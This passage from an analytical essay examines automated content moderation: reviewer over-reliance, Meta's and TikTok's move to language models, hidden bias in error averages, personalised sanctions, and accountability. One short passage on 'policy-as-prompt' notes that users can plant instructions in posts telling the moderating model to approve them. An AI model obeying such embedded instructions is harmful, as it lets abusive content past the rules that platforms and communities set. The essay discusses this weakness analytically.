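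A more direct remedy is to hide the score until the reviewer has made a decision. This reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. It also lets the platform see how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the score, and in which direction. But reviewers have to judge every case in full, so the tool saves little time beyond choosing which cases they see. A platform short of staff could hide the score only for serious interventions and a random sample of the rest.

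A platform could test its reviewers as these experiments did, by mixing cases with known answers into the live queue, some of them wrongly flagged, and counting how many of the errors each reviewer caught. No published study seems to show whether this keeps moderators alert. A reviewer who handles 400 flags a day, four of them planted errors, would see 100 such errors in 25 working days. If they caught half, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way. The planted cases would have to look like ordinary ones, and the reviewer's answers to them must not affect real users.

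### Measuring review

The easiest figure to collect is how often reviewers overrule the tool. It depends on the tool as well as on the reviewer. If P is the tool's precision, c the share of wrong flags that a reviewer overrules and w the share of correct flags that they overrule by mistake, then

overrule rate = (1 − P) × c + P × w.

In an invented example, three reviewers each handle 1,000 flags and overrule 50 of them, a rate of 5%.

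| Reviewer | Wrong flags in the queue | Rightly overruled | Wrongly overruled | Share of wrong flags caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| B | 50 | 3 | 47 | 6% |
| C | 830 | 50 | 0 | 6% |

Reviewer A checks an accurate tool carefully. Reviewer B has the same tool and overrules it more or less at random. Reviewer C has a poor tool and confirms 780 wrong flags, although all of C's overrulings are right. A low overrule rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a reviewer is careful or rubber-stamping, and judging reviewers by the share of their overrulings that are right would make C look like the best of the three. Some official guidance that Green cites treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. A rule like that would put pressure on A to overrule correct flags.

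To estimate c and w, a platform needs experts to judge a random sample of cases without seeing the tool's score or the reviewer's answer. The sample must include flags that the reviewer confirmed, since those contain the mistakes that reviewers rubber-stamped. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of expert-labelled posts that Pinterest uses to score both reviewers and language models. The framework measures agreement between reviewers separately from correctness, because reviewers who misunderstand a rule in the same way will agree with one another. A shared tool can also make reviewers agree even when they are wrong. In the study of video ads, one reviewer marked far fewer scenes than a colleague when neither could see the software's findings, but about as many as the other reviewers when the findings were visible.

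Time per case helps identify reviews that were too short to be real, but one limit for everybody would be unfair. Without explanations, the fastest Snapchat moderator averaged 6.6 seconds per post and the slowest 45. Checking whether each reviewer takes longer over longer or harder cases is more informative. Someone who spends six seconds on both a one-line insult and a comparison of two accounts' histories is probably not reading the histories.

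None of these figures counts errors of omission, because reviewers see only the cases the tool flagged. To count them, somebody has to read a random sample of unflagged cases, and for rare offences the sample has to be large. In the example of a million accounts, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged accounts would contain only about ten ban evaders.

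## The case for letting the system decide

If hurried reviewers confirm wrong flags and sometimes overturn correct ones, a platform may reasonably ask why they should have the final word. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and TikTok are both shifting decisions from people to software. Saving money is probably part of the reason, but there is also a good argument for the change that is unrelated to money.

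### What software can do better

People cannot review everything on a large platform. Users of Facebook and Instagram produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content a quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Reviewing 200 billion of them in a quarter, at one second each, would take more than 100,000 people working full time. So software has to do the searching, and the dispute is about who decides what happens to the content it finds. Speed matters in that decision too, because people keep falling for a scam while it waits for review.

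Software can also be more consistent than moderators. Koshy and colleagues cite a 23% disagreement rate between pairs of moderators. If every comment had one right answer, one of the two was wrong each time they disagreed, so the average moderator was wrong on at least 11.5% of comments. Many comments have no single right answer, so the true error rate could be lower.

Without software, content in some languages may not be reviewed at all. Meta (2026) says that it previously covered around 80 languages and that its newer systems work in the languages of 98% of people online.

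Automation could also spare people much suffering. In *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026), Lynda Ouazar, who moderated TikTok videos for three years, describes work that involved child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm and terrorist material. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF (2026), writes of "devastating mental health consequences" for moderators, who are often badly paid, and adds that the people who train the models face similar material. There are probably fewer of them, since one labelled example can help a model recognise many similar videos, but somebody has to label new examples whenever the rules or the material change. Sparing moderators this harm is a good reason to automate the review of graphic videos, but not decisions about satire.

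The most important argument for letting the system decide is that a more accurate system would wrong fewer users. Someone who loses a post or an account by mistake is wronged whether a person or a program made the mistake. Meta estimated that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in the third quarter of 2025, which could mean up to 200 million mistakes among 200 billion items. If the true number were a tenth of that, a system that made 13% fewer mistakes would spare 2.6 million posts a quarter. Anyone who still wants a person to decide has to show that the accuracy figures are wrong, or that human decisions offer users something worth those extra mistakes.

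### What Meta and TikTok changed

In January 2025, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that automatic scanning for every kind of violation had caused "too many mistakes", according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). Meta narrowed the scanning to serious violations. By December it was testing large language models, and said that in one test they had spotted accounts impersonating celebrities better than both its older software and its reviewers.

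In March 2026 Meta announced that it would introduce such systems across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It said it would switch to a system only after that system had consistently outperformed current methods. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people would still write the rules, train and evaluate the models, and make the most serious decisions, including the final decision on appeals of disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

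Meta has published these results:

| Announced | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Adult sexual solicitation | twice as many violations found as by review teams, over 60% fewer mistakes |
| March 2026 | Scams that steal login details | 5,000 attempts a day that no review team had caught |
| March 2026 | Celebrity impersonation | over 80% fewer user reports about the most impersonated celebrities |
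| March 2026 | Scam advertisements | 7% fewer views of ads with scams and other serious violations |
| By June 2026 | Average for the newer systems | 13% fewer mistakes than people, 10% more violations found |

Only the first and last rows compare software's mistakes with people's. The others suggest that the software catches more, but a system can catch more by acting more often. Meta does not say how many innocent accounts and advertisers it stopped.

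The change went faster than "the next few years" might suggest. In June the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people, and that Meta wanted them to handle nine in ten for some types of content by the end of the year. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) repeats the newspaper's account that the change would save billions of dollars, though Meta disputes that cost is the motive. This is a bigger step than automating the search, because the models now do much of the checking that human review was supposed to provide.

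According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, one insider said Meta's models still removed harmless posts or quietly hid them from other users, and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Other employees complained that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance, which Meta denied.

On 25 November the Guardian published further accounts from employees. They described "skeleton teams" after layoffs that had cut some groups by half or two-thirds, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). They said the software missed nuance, especially outside English, and that wrongly punished users found it harder to get help. Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that one employee told the Guardian of trying to contact teams about a problem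 and discovering that they no longer existed. Meta replied that its latest tests showed 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found, that users could appeal, and that claims of political bias were baseless.

Meta gave the same two percentages in June. Either performance held steady for five months while the systems took on more work, or Meta was repeating an old result. The employees are anonymous and may have lost colleagues to the change, but they also see cases that outsiders do not. Both accounts could be true, because a system can make fewer mistakes on average while the remaining mistakes become harder to correct.

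TikTok has gone further and published less about accuracy. It announced in August 2025 that it would lay off hundreds of moderators in London. In the second quarter of 2026 it removed more than 188 million videos, over 97% of them through automated detection, according to Elton. That percentage measures software's share of removals, so a program that removed videos at random would also score well. It also omits violations that nobody caught. Ouazar defends human moderators because they find what the software misses, and they could be finding the worst videos while accounting for under 3% of removals.

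### What 13% fewer mistakes would mean

Meta has not explained what it counts as a mistake. Its own estimate for late 2025 was that about one removal in ten was wrong. If reviewers make mistakes at that rate, 1,000 removals include 900 correct ones and 100 mistakes. If "13% fewer mistakes" refers to the number of wrongful removals, the software would remove 990 posts correctly and 87 by mistake, so about one removal in twelve would still be wrong. If it refers to the share of removals that are wrong, that share would fall from 10% to 8.7%, and the software would make 94 wrongful removals along with the same 990 correct ones.

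On either reading, the software does better on both counts, and a platform that ignored this gain would be harming users for no good reason. But the gain is small enough that the details of the test matter. Reviewers would make as few mistakes as the software if they avoided 13 of every 100 they now make. Either more time per case or permission to consider context might achieve that.

In its published descriptions, Meta refers only to "review teams", "people" and "humans", without saying whether these were contractors working to a quota or how long they had for each case. If they were rushed, the test compared software with human review that Meta had designed to be quick. That is still the right comparison for deciding whether to replace the present arrangement now. But it does not show whether the money saved would have been better spent on slower, more careful review, or how volunteers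 who know their own community would compare.

### Who decided what was a mistake

Meta counts its software's mistakes by comparing the software's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers". This is sensible, since they know the rules best, and much better than using the ordinary reviewers the software might replace. However, a decision then counts as a mistake only if it differs from what Meta's experts would have decided. If the experts misread a dialect or apply a rule too harshly to one political movement, software that does the same is scored as correct.

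The models also learned partly from reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise online. If those reviewers and the experts shared a blind spot, it would be in both the training data and the answer key, so this kind of test could not detect it.

Meta's other reports show how much its measurements can depend on the people who label the content. According to *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta's estimate of how common adult nudity and sexual activity were on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% after it changed its reviewers' training in late 2025. Meta attributes the apparent rise to the training's effect on how reviewers labelled the samples. That change of about half is much larger than the 13% difference between software and people. The two measurements are not the same, and rare violations are especially sensitive to labelling, but the example is a good reason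 to ask how stable Meta's answer key is. Meta has also started using AI to help measure how common violations are. If related models both enforce the rules and estimate what enforcement missed, the estimate will not include the errors they share.

Outsiders could check much of this if Meta published its test cases, or at least its results by language and type of violation. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, asked the company to do so on behalf of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions.

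### What an average can hide

The large gain on sexual solicitation and the modest average come from different tests, but together they suggest that results vary a lot by type of violation. If solicitation accounted for a tenth of reviewers' mistakes and the software cut those by 60%, cutting the rest by just under 8% would produce an average reduction of 13%. The software could even be worse than people on some types of violation.

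The same can happen with languages. In this invented example, reviewers make mistakes on 10% of posts in every language.

| Languages | Posts | Reviewers' mistakes | Software's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well served | 9,000 | 900 | 720 |
| Poorly served | 1,000 | 100 | 150 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 870 |

The software makes 13% fewer mistakes than human moderators overall, but 50% more in the poorly served languages. Speakers of those languages are worse off, which is hard to see in the average because there are few of them.

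York and McSherry cite a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, which found errors and bias in labelled data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies had hired few annotators who spoke them. They also cite a leaked 2020 Meta document, according to which the company's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. That figure describes much older technology and should not be used to judge today's language models. The shortage of annotators is a more lasting problem because it affects testing as well as training. A company with few Kiswahili speakers to label posts also has few to check the software's decisions, so software is hardest to evaluate in the languages where it could help the most.

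Defenders of automation rightly point out that human review is uneven too. Reviewers who barely speak a language also make more mistakes in it. On Wikipedia, moderators were harsher on people without accounts before any flag appeared, and details such as an offer of compensation swayed participants in the Dianping study. Bias in software is also easier to measure. A company can run a model on thousands of pairs of posts that differ only in dialect or in the name of a politician and see how often the answer changes. Testing human reviewers this way would be slow and expensive, and the results would be out of date once enough of them had left. This is a strong argument for automated decisions if the company runs the tests and acts on the results.

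### Mistakes that repeat

Suppose 1,000 people post the same joke, which breaks no rule, and 1,000 different reviewers each have a 10% chance of misreading it. About 100 people lose their posts. A model with an 8.7% error rate will usually get the joke right for everyone, but if it gets it wrong, it may remove all 1,000 posts. Over many jokes, the model wrongly removes fewer posts, 87 per 1,000 on average, but its mistakes affect whole groups at once, and the people in a group may share a dialect or a political cause.

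A model's tendency to repeat its mistakes also makes appeals less useful. If the 100 people whom reviewers wronged all appeal to a second reviewer, who is also wrong 10% of the time, about 10 will still be without their posts. If the 87 people harmed by the model's mistakes appeal to the same model, it will probably give the same answer, and nearly all of them will lose. The difference is smaller in practice, since reviewers who follow the same instructions share some mistakes, and a platform could send appeals to a different model. But a platform that wants appeals to correct its errors needs a second reviewer that makes different mistakes, and a person is one obvious candidate.

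One advantage of repeated mistakes is that a company can find and fix them together. Once somebody notices the joke, Meta can correct the model and restore all 1,000 posts, whereas the errors of 1,000 reviewers leave no pattern. Meta reports that a bug more than doubled its wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025. A problem that large is easy to see in the totals, but a model that misreads one minority's slang would barely change them. Somebody has to look for that kind of error, which is harder for very small teams.

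The timing of a mistake can matter as much as the number of mistakes. On 17 October 2026, during a national day of action, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*). Meta first blamed unusually high activity, then said its security software had reacted wrongly to an AI tool that was reading profiles and posts in bursts. In an accuracy test, this would count as one mistake, the same as a wrongly deleted holiday photo. The mistake came from a security system, so it doesn't show that the new language models are bad at judging posts.

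Outsiders can seldom tell which system made a decision. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that Meta attributed five wrongful bans raised by the New York Times in July to its older tools. That may well be true, but unless Meta labels its decisions by system, nobody else can count the new models' failures. Campaigners' counts don't measure those failures either. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The rise could partly reflect more people reporting to the group, and the counts don't separate wrongful takedowns from deserved ones.

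Brazil better indicates where Meta thinks people are needed. Shortly before the presidential runoff on 25 October, the country's electoral court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally after President Lula's campaign accused the company of restricting his posts. Meta denied unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. It told the court that, among other measures, people would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Meta made this promise under threat of a daily fine, but human review is also the better choice under the threshold rule, since a wrongful restriction in the last days of an election does serious harm and reviewing a few accounts takes little work.

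### Rules written as instructions

Most moderators cannot train a model, but they can write their rules in ordinary language and instruct a general-purpose model to apply them, an approach called policy-as-prompt. It is attractive because moderators can change a rule by editing a sentence instead of retraining the model. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* argues that this cannot replace a community's own moderation, for technical and social reasons.

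A moderator's rules are only one layer of a model's instructions. The model's developer sets instructions that take priority, and the moderator's rules are supposed to apply only where they are compatible with those. Users can also attack the system by writing a post that contains instructions, such as telling the model to approve the post. So a rule that looks binding may not reliably control what the model does.

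These problems are less serious for Meta, which recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, and therefore controls every layer. Moderators of a small forum who rent a model are more exposed, since an update by the developer could change how the model applies their rules without any decision by the forum. Testing each rule on old posts, as Reddit's Rules Hub allows, catches some of these failures, but moderators would have to repeat the tests whenever the model changed.

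The social objection would apply even to a model that followed its instructions perfectly. Volunteers learn what their community's rules mean by applying them to awkward cases and arguing about the results. If a model handles those cases, the volunteers lose the practice and may get worse at revising the rules. They may also start to write rules that suit the model instead of the members. Some may keep their instructions to the model secret so that users cannot get around them, and members would then be subject to rules they cannot read. The paper concludes that models should only assist human decisions or supplement deliberation, partly because a model cannot take responsibility.

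The paper makes arguments but reports no experiment, so we don't know how much expertise volunteers would lose. They would probably lose little by handing spam over to the system and have more time for the hard cases.

### Accepting automation and setting conditions

At the start of the pandemic, when platforms sent moderators home and relied more on software, EFF argued that the extra automation should be temporary. It now treats automation as permanent and asks under what conditions companies should use it. York and McSherry make eight recommendations, including that companies disclose when they use automation, audit it for bias with particular attention to poorly served languages and conflict zones, and have people decide appeals promptly. Another is that lawmakers avoid rules that in effect force platforms to automate.

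Their first recommendation is that software should help human moderators, not replace them. Taken literally, this would rule out much of what Meta and TikTok now do. But they also endorse the Santa Clara Principles, a less strict set of moderation standards that allows automated removals and suspensions, with or without human review, when there is "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality and accuracy of the process.

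If Meta's figures are right, the two standards lead to different results. Under the first, Meta should keep a person in each decision even where the software makes fewer mistakes. Under the second, it could let the software decide, but justifying that confidence requires stronger evidence than an average from its own tests. The second seems the better standard for routine cases, because it protects users from careless reviewers as well as faulty software. To meet it, a company could publish error rates for each language and type of violation, measured by outsiders, and keep human review wherever the software had not yet done better than reviewers.

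## Fairness when the intervention is fitted to the user

After deciding that a user broke a rule, most platforms choose a response based on the offence, and sometimes also on the user's record. Some researchers want platforms to choose based on how that particular user will probably react.

### The proposal

Cresci, Trujillo and Fagni (2022), in *Personalized Interventions for Online Moderation*, object that platforms apply each intervention to everybody in the same way. Twitter's warning to discourage toxic tweets, for instance, was the same for every user. They compare this to giving all patients the same cure, and want moderation to follow the example of personalised medicine. Software would use each user's posts, account details and relationships to build a profile that includes personality traits and "social vulnerabilities". A second model would then use the profile to estimate which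 available intervention would work best on that person.

They compare this second step to the systems that recommend films and music, but a user cannot ignore a suspension the way a viewer can ignore a bad recommendation.

The fairness of a personalised intervention depends a lot on which part the platform personalises. Hardly anyone would object to a warning in the user's own language, or one that explains the rule more fully to a newcomer. But if the severity varies, two people who did the same thing get different penalties. The proposal by Cresci and colleagues is broad enough to cover both. They acknowledge that some people might use such tools to manipulate users instead of persuading them, and a message written around somebody's vulnerabilities is already close to manipulation. They also doubt that platforms will pursue careful moderation where it hurts their investors.

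### How differently users reacted to one ban

There is good evidence that people react differently to the same intervention. In *Make Reddit Great Again*, Trujillo and Cresci (2022) found that core users of r/The_Donald responded differently to Reddit's measures against it before the Great Ban, and suggested designing interventions for different groups. Cima and colleagues then measured reactions to the ban with software that scores a comment's toxicity from 0 to 1. Users who left Reddit had averaged 0.167 before the ban. The average for those who stayed fell from 0.147 to 0.141, while regulars of three large subreddits that Reddit had not closed hardly changed (0.120 to 0.119). After allowing for general trends on the site, the researchers put the fall among users who stayed at 4.1%.

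Changes in score varied between communities and users. The average score of r/GenderCritical regulars who stayed on Reddit fell from 0.167 to 0.141, while the corresponding average for r/The_Donald was 0.145 both before and after. Scores rose by more than 0.1 for about 5% of the users who stayed, or some 700 people. The paper calls this an increase of over 70%, but that percentage is relative to the average user's score, so one person's percentage increase could be much larger or smaller. Some of these changes would have happened without the ban, but the spread of scores widened more among the banned communities' users than in the comparison group, so the ban probably pushed some people towards worse behaviour.

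It is much harder to predict who those people will be. Fan, Jang and Lee (2025), in *Not Everyone Feels the Same*, studied 1,798 users of the same banned communities who had each posted at least three highly toxic comments. In the three months after the ban, the toxic share of their comments fell for 81.3% of them and rose for 18.7%. Almost half posted no toxic comments.

Those figures probably make the ban look more effective than it was. The researchers picked people for having behaved badly, and such people tend to look better later even without a ban. The group also wrote far less, about 82 comments each after the ban compared with 461 before. Someone who kept writing one toxic comment per 100 would have a 44% chance of writing none among 82. Without a comparison group, nobody can separate these effects from the ban's.

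Fan and colleagues then tried to explain the differences between users with nine measures of their earlier behaviour. Frequent posters were more likely to become more toxic, and people who kept to few communities were less likely to do so. Together, the measures explained about 7% of the variation. A platform that chose penalties from such a profile would be guessing about most people. In *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation*, many of the traits that helped predict one kind of change were of little use for predicting another, so the profile would also have to change with the platform's aim.

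### Two users who break the same rule

Suppose Ana and Ben post the same insult. A model estimates that, if suspended for a week, Ana is 80% likely to leave the platform and Ben is 20% likely to leave. The platform warns Ana and suspends Ben.

Some reasons could justify suspending Ben but only warning Ana. Ben may have had two earlier warnings for the same thing, and Ana none. He may have aimed his insult at someone he had been following from thread to thread, which would make him a greater risk to that person and mean that he and Ana did not do the same thing. Or a warning may be enough to stop Ana but not Ben, in which case suspending Ana would hurt her and protect nobody. To rely on that last reason, the platform would need evidence of how warnings affect people like Ana, which a forecast of who will leave does not provide.

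Ana's value to the platform could not justify treating her more leniently. If she has two million followers and advertisers pay to appear beside her posts, that has no bearing on how much the insult hurt or whether she will repeat it. Favouring her would also reward users for threatening to leave and penalise loyal ones. One way to test a reason is to imagine giving it to Ben. He could dispute a claim about his record or about the person he followed, but "We suspended you because we did not expect you to leave" gives him nothing to dispute, and few platforms would want to send it.

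In practice the good and bad reasons can be hard to tell apart. Tessa and colleagues, who built the model that predicted departures after the Great Ban, suggest that administrators could adjust their strategy to the forecast, which they made partly out of concern about lost revenue. An administrator might spare Ana because she might otherwise move to a more extreme site, or to protect advertising income. The score would be the same in both cases, so only a written reason would show which motive applied.

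#### Equal measures and unequal effects

The best defence of fitting the penalty to the person is that the same penalty can affect two people very differently. A week's suspension harms someone who sells pottery through their account much more than someone who posts jokes. Some countries set fines according to income for a similar reason. On this view, a suspension would harm Ana, who would leave for good, more than Ben, who would return after a week.

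The principle seems right, but the likelihood of leaving is a poor measure of the burden. People who have already lost some interest in a platform leave easily and lose little, while someone who depends on it for friends or income comes back because they need it. So the suspension may well hurt Ben more than Ana.

The objection is that like cases must be treated alike. Under this principle, people can be treated differently only if the difference rests on something relevant to the rule or the penalty, and the same standard applies to everyone. Fines based on income can meet this requirement, because officials can check a person's income and the person can correct mistakes. A forecast is much harder to contest, since Ben cannot prove that he would have left.

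The forecast's mistakes may also favour one group. The abandonment model wrongly flagged many r/ChapoTrapHouse members as leavers, so a platform that was lenient with predicted leavers would have spared most of that forum's stayers but hardly any of r/The_Donald's, for the same conduct. A platform that wants to consider hardship would do better to ask users about it or rely on facts they can check.

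### Leaving after a ban and leaving because of it

The 80% and the 20% also don't show what a suspension would change. Let Y be 1 if a user leaves and 0 if they stay. Y(1) is the outcome if the platform suspends the user, and Y(0) is the outcome if it doesn't. Only one of the two ever happens, so nobody can observe the effect on a single person. For users with characteristics x, the average effect is

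E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x],

the share who would leave if suspended minus the share who would leave anyway. A model that learns only from users who received the intervention estimates the first part, E[Y(1) | x], and can't estimate the second. In this example the second part is invented:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves if suspended | 80% | 20% |
| Leaves if not suspended | 75% | 2% |
| Effect of the suspension | 5 points | 18 points |

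Ana was probably going to leave anyway. If the platform wants to avoid driving people away, it should spare Ben, even though the forecast suggested sparing Ana.

The abandonment model labelled 91% of its test users correctly, but it had no comparison group, because every user in its data had been a regular in one of the closed communities. Its strongest feature was whether a user's commenting elsewhere on Reddit was already falling, as one would expect of people who were leaving anyway. Cima and colleagues selected users who had commented in every month from December 2019 to March 2020, and did not require later comments because some of the communities had gone quiet by April. Someone who gave up Reddit in May, weeks before the ban, could therefore count as having left after it.

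The ban clearly affected the group as a whole, because departures were about 14 percentage points higher than in the comparison group. But that average could come from a moderate effect on everyone or a very large effect on a few people, and a platform choosing between Ana and Ben would need to know which.

An experiment could provide this. For offences where either measure would be acceptable, the platform would choose at random between a warning and a suspension, then compare similar users. Reliably detecting a difference as small as 80% versus 75% would take about 1,100 people like Ana in each group. Cresci and colleagues point out that researchers usually cannot run such tests without the platform.

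Existing data only partly fill the gap. Cerulli and colleagues describe how researchers turn behaviour before and after an intervention into labels for training predictive models. Their dataset includes both the quarantine of r/ChapoTrapHouse in August 2019 and its ban ten months later, so researchers can compare one community's reactions to two measures. But the quarantine had already affected the people subject to the ban, so the comparison is not equivalent to an experiment.

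Leaving may also be the wrong outcome to predict. If the platform's aim is to stop insults, it needs to know how likely Ana and Ben are to insult someone again after a warning and after a suspension.

### Moderation as a control problem

Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation*, go further and choose each measure for its expected effect on the whole platform. Control theory is the branch of engineering behind thermostats, which measure the temperature, compare it with a target and correct the difference. Here the software measures how harmful posts are in total, how much users post and how much engagement the posts get. It then picks the measures that it expects to bring the platform closest to its targets. It tries to minimise

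Σ w × (predicted value − target)² + w_prop × Σ P,

where the first sum runs over the three properties and each w is the weight on one of them. P is a penalty for a measure out of proportion to the post, and w_prop is the weight on that penalty. The researchers gave each measure a range of severity in which it counts as proportionate.

| Measure | Proportionate for severity | Assumed effect |
|---|---|---|
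| No action | 0 to 0.2 | none |
| Warning | 0.2 to 0.4 | user's later posts 10% less harmful |
| Demotion | 0.4 to 0.6 | post counts 75% less |
| Removal | 0.6 to 0.8 | post gone, user 20% less harmful and 20% less active |
| Ban | 0.8 to 1 | post gone, user never posts again |

If a post's severity is outside the range for a measure, the penalty is the square of its distance from that range. The penalty for a ban is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 if the post has severity 0.7, and 0.25 if it has severity 0.3. The software can still choose a disproportionate measure if the expected benefit to the platform is larger than the penalty.

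The simulation covered 10,000 users over 100 time steps, with and without a temporary surge of harmful posts. One controller forecast the effects of its choices up to 50 steps ahead. The other corrected for the current gap from the targets, whether that gap was growing, and the gap accumulated so far. These are the average scores over ten runs, where lower is better.

| Moderator | Ordinary conditions | Surge |
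|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0.621 | 1.565 |
| Removes posts above 0.7 | 0.677 | 1.298 |
| Removes posts above an adjustable threshold | 0.625 | 1.310 |
| Matches the measure to the severity | 0.315 | 1.241 |
| Forecasting controller | 0.080 | 0.912 |
| Correcting controller | 0.065 | 0.661 |

Under ordinary conditions, the controllers used milder measures than the rule that matched the measure to the severity. The forecasting controller never banned anyone. This supports the idea that gentler measures can work as well as harsher ones, although the simulation favours gentler measures by assuming that the effects of warnings never wear off and add up when warnings are repeated.

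The scores also depend on what the researchers chose to reward. They set the targets for activity and engagement at the levels of a platform without any moderation, so removing a harmful post worsens the moderator's score on both. Under ordinary conditions, doing nothing therefore scored better than removing the worst posts. The controllers had a further advantage because they were designed to minimise the score used to judge them.

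One reason to include activity is to protect "platforms' economic interests", which makes Ana's value to the platform relevant again. Banning someone who posts fifty times a week removes more activity than banning someone who posts once, so the software will tend to spare the prolific user unless it predicts that many of their posts will be harmful. The researchers say their framework does not settle what platforms ought to optimise. It does express the trade-off as a number, so an auditor could ask to see the weight on activity. A manager who quietly favours profitable users leaves no such record.

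During the surge, the correcting controller used harsher measures on severe posts than before. Two users could therefore write equally harmful posts a week apart and get different penalties because of how other people had behaved in between. A platform may have good reason to be stricter during a riot or an election. But users can only adjust to stricter enforcement if the platform announces it, and a controller that reacts at every step changes penalties without notice.

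### How past sanctions shape the next ones

Past conduct seemed the safest reason for treating Ana and Ben differently, but a user's record contains only the offences moderators caught. In an invented example, two groups each have 100 members who break a rule twice, and the platform suspends anyone with two recorded offences. Moderators catch 30% of offences in the group they watch more closely and 15% in the other.

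- Closely watched group: 100 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 9 suspensions.
- Other group: 100 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25 suspensions.

If users offend twice and the platform suspends them after two recorded offences, a group watched twice as closely will be suspended four times as often for the same conduct. With three offences and suspension after three recorded offences, it would be suspended eight times as often. A model trained on these suspensions will associate the group's traits with risk and recommend harsher measures for its members. Their records then get longer, and the next version of the model learns from them.

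Another kind of feedback is harder to notice. Suppose a model wrongly concludes that warnings don't work on people with new accounts. If the platform then suspends all of them, it never collects the data that would reveal the mistake. In an appendix, Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues sketch a controller that updates its estimates after each intervention and sometimes chooses a measure partly to learn its effect. They have not tested it, and using it would amount to experimenting on users.

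A platform could limit the harm by experimenting only with leniency. It could randomly pick 5% of the people it was about to suspend for minor offences and warn them instead. With 2,000 such cases a month, it would warn 100 people. If 30 of them broke the rule again, the estimated reoffending rate would be 30%, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, or about half that after four months. The platform would still treat similar cases differently, but everybody would have the same chance of a warning and nobody would get a harsher penalty than the rules provide.

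### Who gets a second review

A platform can also distribute human review unfairly. Under a programme called cross-check, Meta gave selected prominent users' posts an extra round of review before removing them. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* presents the programme as a protection against wrongful removals. Meta asked the Oversight Board how to reconcile cross-check with applying its rules fairly and objectively.

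In its December 2022 opinion, the Oversight Board found that the programme "appears more directly structured to satisfy business concerns" than to protect human rights, because Meta had largely chosen the protected users for commercial reasons. Posts that Meta would otherwise have removed quickly stayed up longer and could do harm in the meantime. Meta had also not tracked whether cross-check made its decisions more accurate, which is perhaps the most damaging finding because accuracy was the justification for the programme.

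Cross-check shows that adding human review does not make moderation fairer if the platform decides who gets it by their value to the business. Suppose a company can afford 1,000 extra reviews of planned removals. If 2% of the removals planned for its business partners are wrong, careful reviewers would prevent 20 mistakes by checking 1,000 of them. If 15% are wrong in a language that its software handles badly, the same reviewers would prevent 150 mistakes by checking 1,000 removals in that language instead.

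Prominence can still be a fair reason for extra review when a mistake would harm the audience as well as the author. For example, Meta promised in Brazil that people would review restrictions on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. The promise applied to both candidates, and the reason for it was public.

How much Meta has changed cross-check is unclear. It agreed to respond to the Board's recommendations within 90 days, and its page about the programme, last updated in November 2024, still describes cross-check as a current system. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the company had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations on all subjects by the end of 2025. But Meta does not always agree in full, and it lists some recommendations as "Implementing in Part".

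The question matters more now that language models handle about half of the review requests that used to go to Meta's staff, because users have a harder time getting a person to take a second look. Meta could answer it by publishing how many users are on the list for each reason, and how often it wrongly removes posts by listed users and by everyone else.

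## Who answers for a decision

A second review protects a user only if the person doing it can change the outcome. Accountability in Bovens's sense also requires that someone can question the decision afterwards and that a poor answer has consequences.

### What it takes to question a ban

In an invented example, Marta has sold second-hand books through her account for nine years. A tool that looks for ban evaders gives the account a score of 0.93, mainly because it shares an internet address with her lodger's account, which moderators banned last month. The platform sends every account that scores above 0.90 to a reviewer. The reviewer confirms the flag after 14 seconds, and Marta loses her account.

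Whether anybody discovers the mistake depends on what the platform has put in place.

| Requirement | In Marta's case | What it lets somebody find out |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer with the authority and time to overrule the tool | The reviewer may clear any flag but must finish 1,500 cases a day | An auditor can work out that an eight-hour day allows 19 seconds per case, too little to compare two accounts |
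| A record of the score, the evidence seen and the reason given | Score 0.93, threshold 0.90, post histories not opened, reason "same address" | An auditor can see that the reviewer only repeated the tool's evidence |
| A notice the user can understand | "We think you are a user we banned last month, because you share an internet connection" | Marta learns what to dispute, and thinks of her lodger |
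| An appeal to someone who did not make the first decision | A second reviewer reads Marta's explanation and both accounts' posts | Marta finds out whether the ban survives facts the tool lacked |
| An outside body able to examine patterns | An auditor can read the records of every ban for evasion | The public learns whether Marta's ban was an isolated mistake |

The requirements depend on one another. If the notice said only that Marta had broken the rules, she would probably use her appeal to defend her book listings. If the second reviewer saw only the score and the first verdict, they would have little reason to disagree with either.

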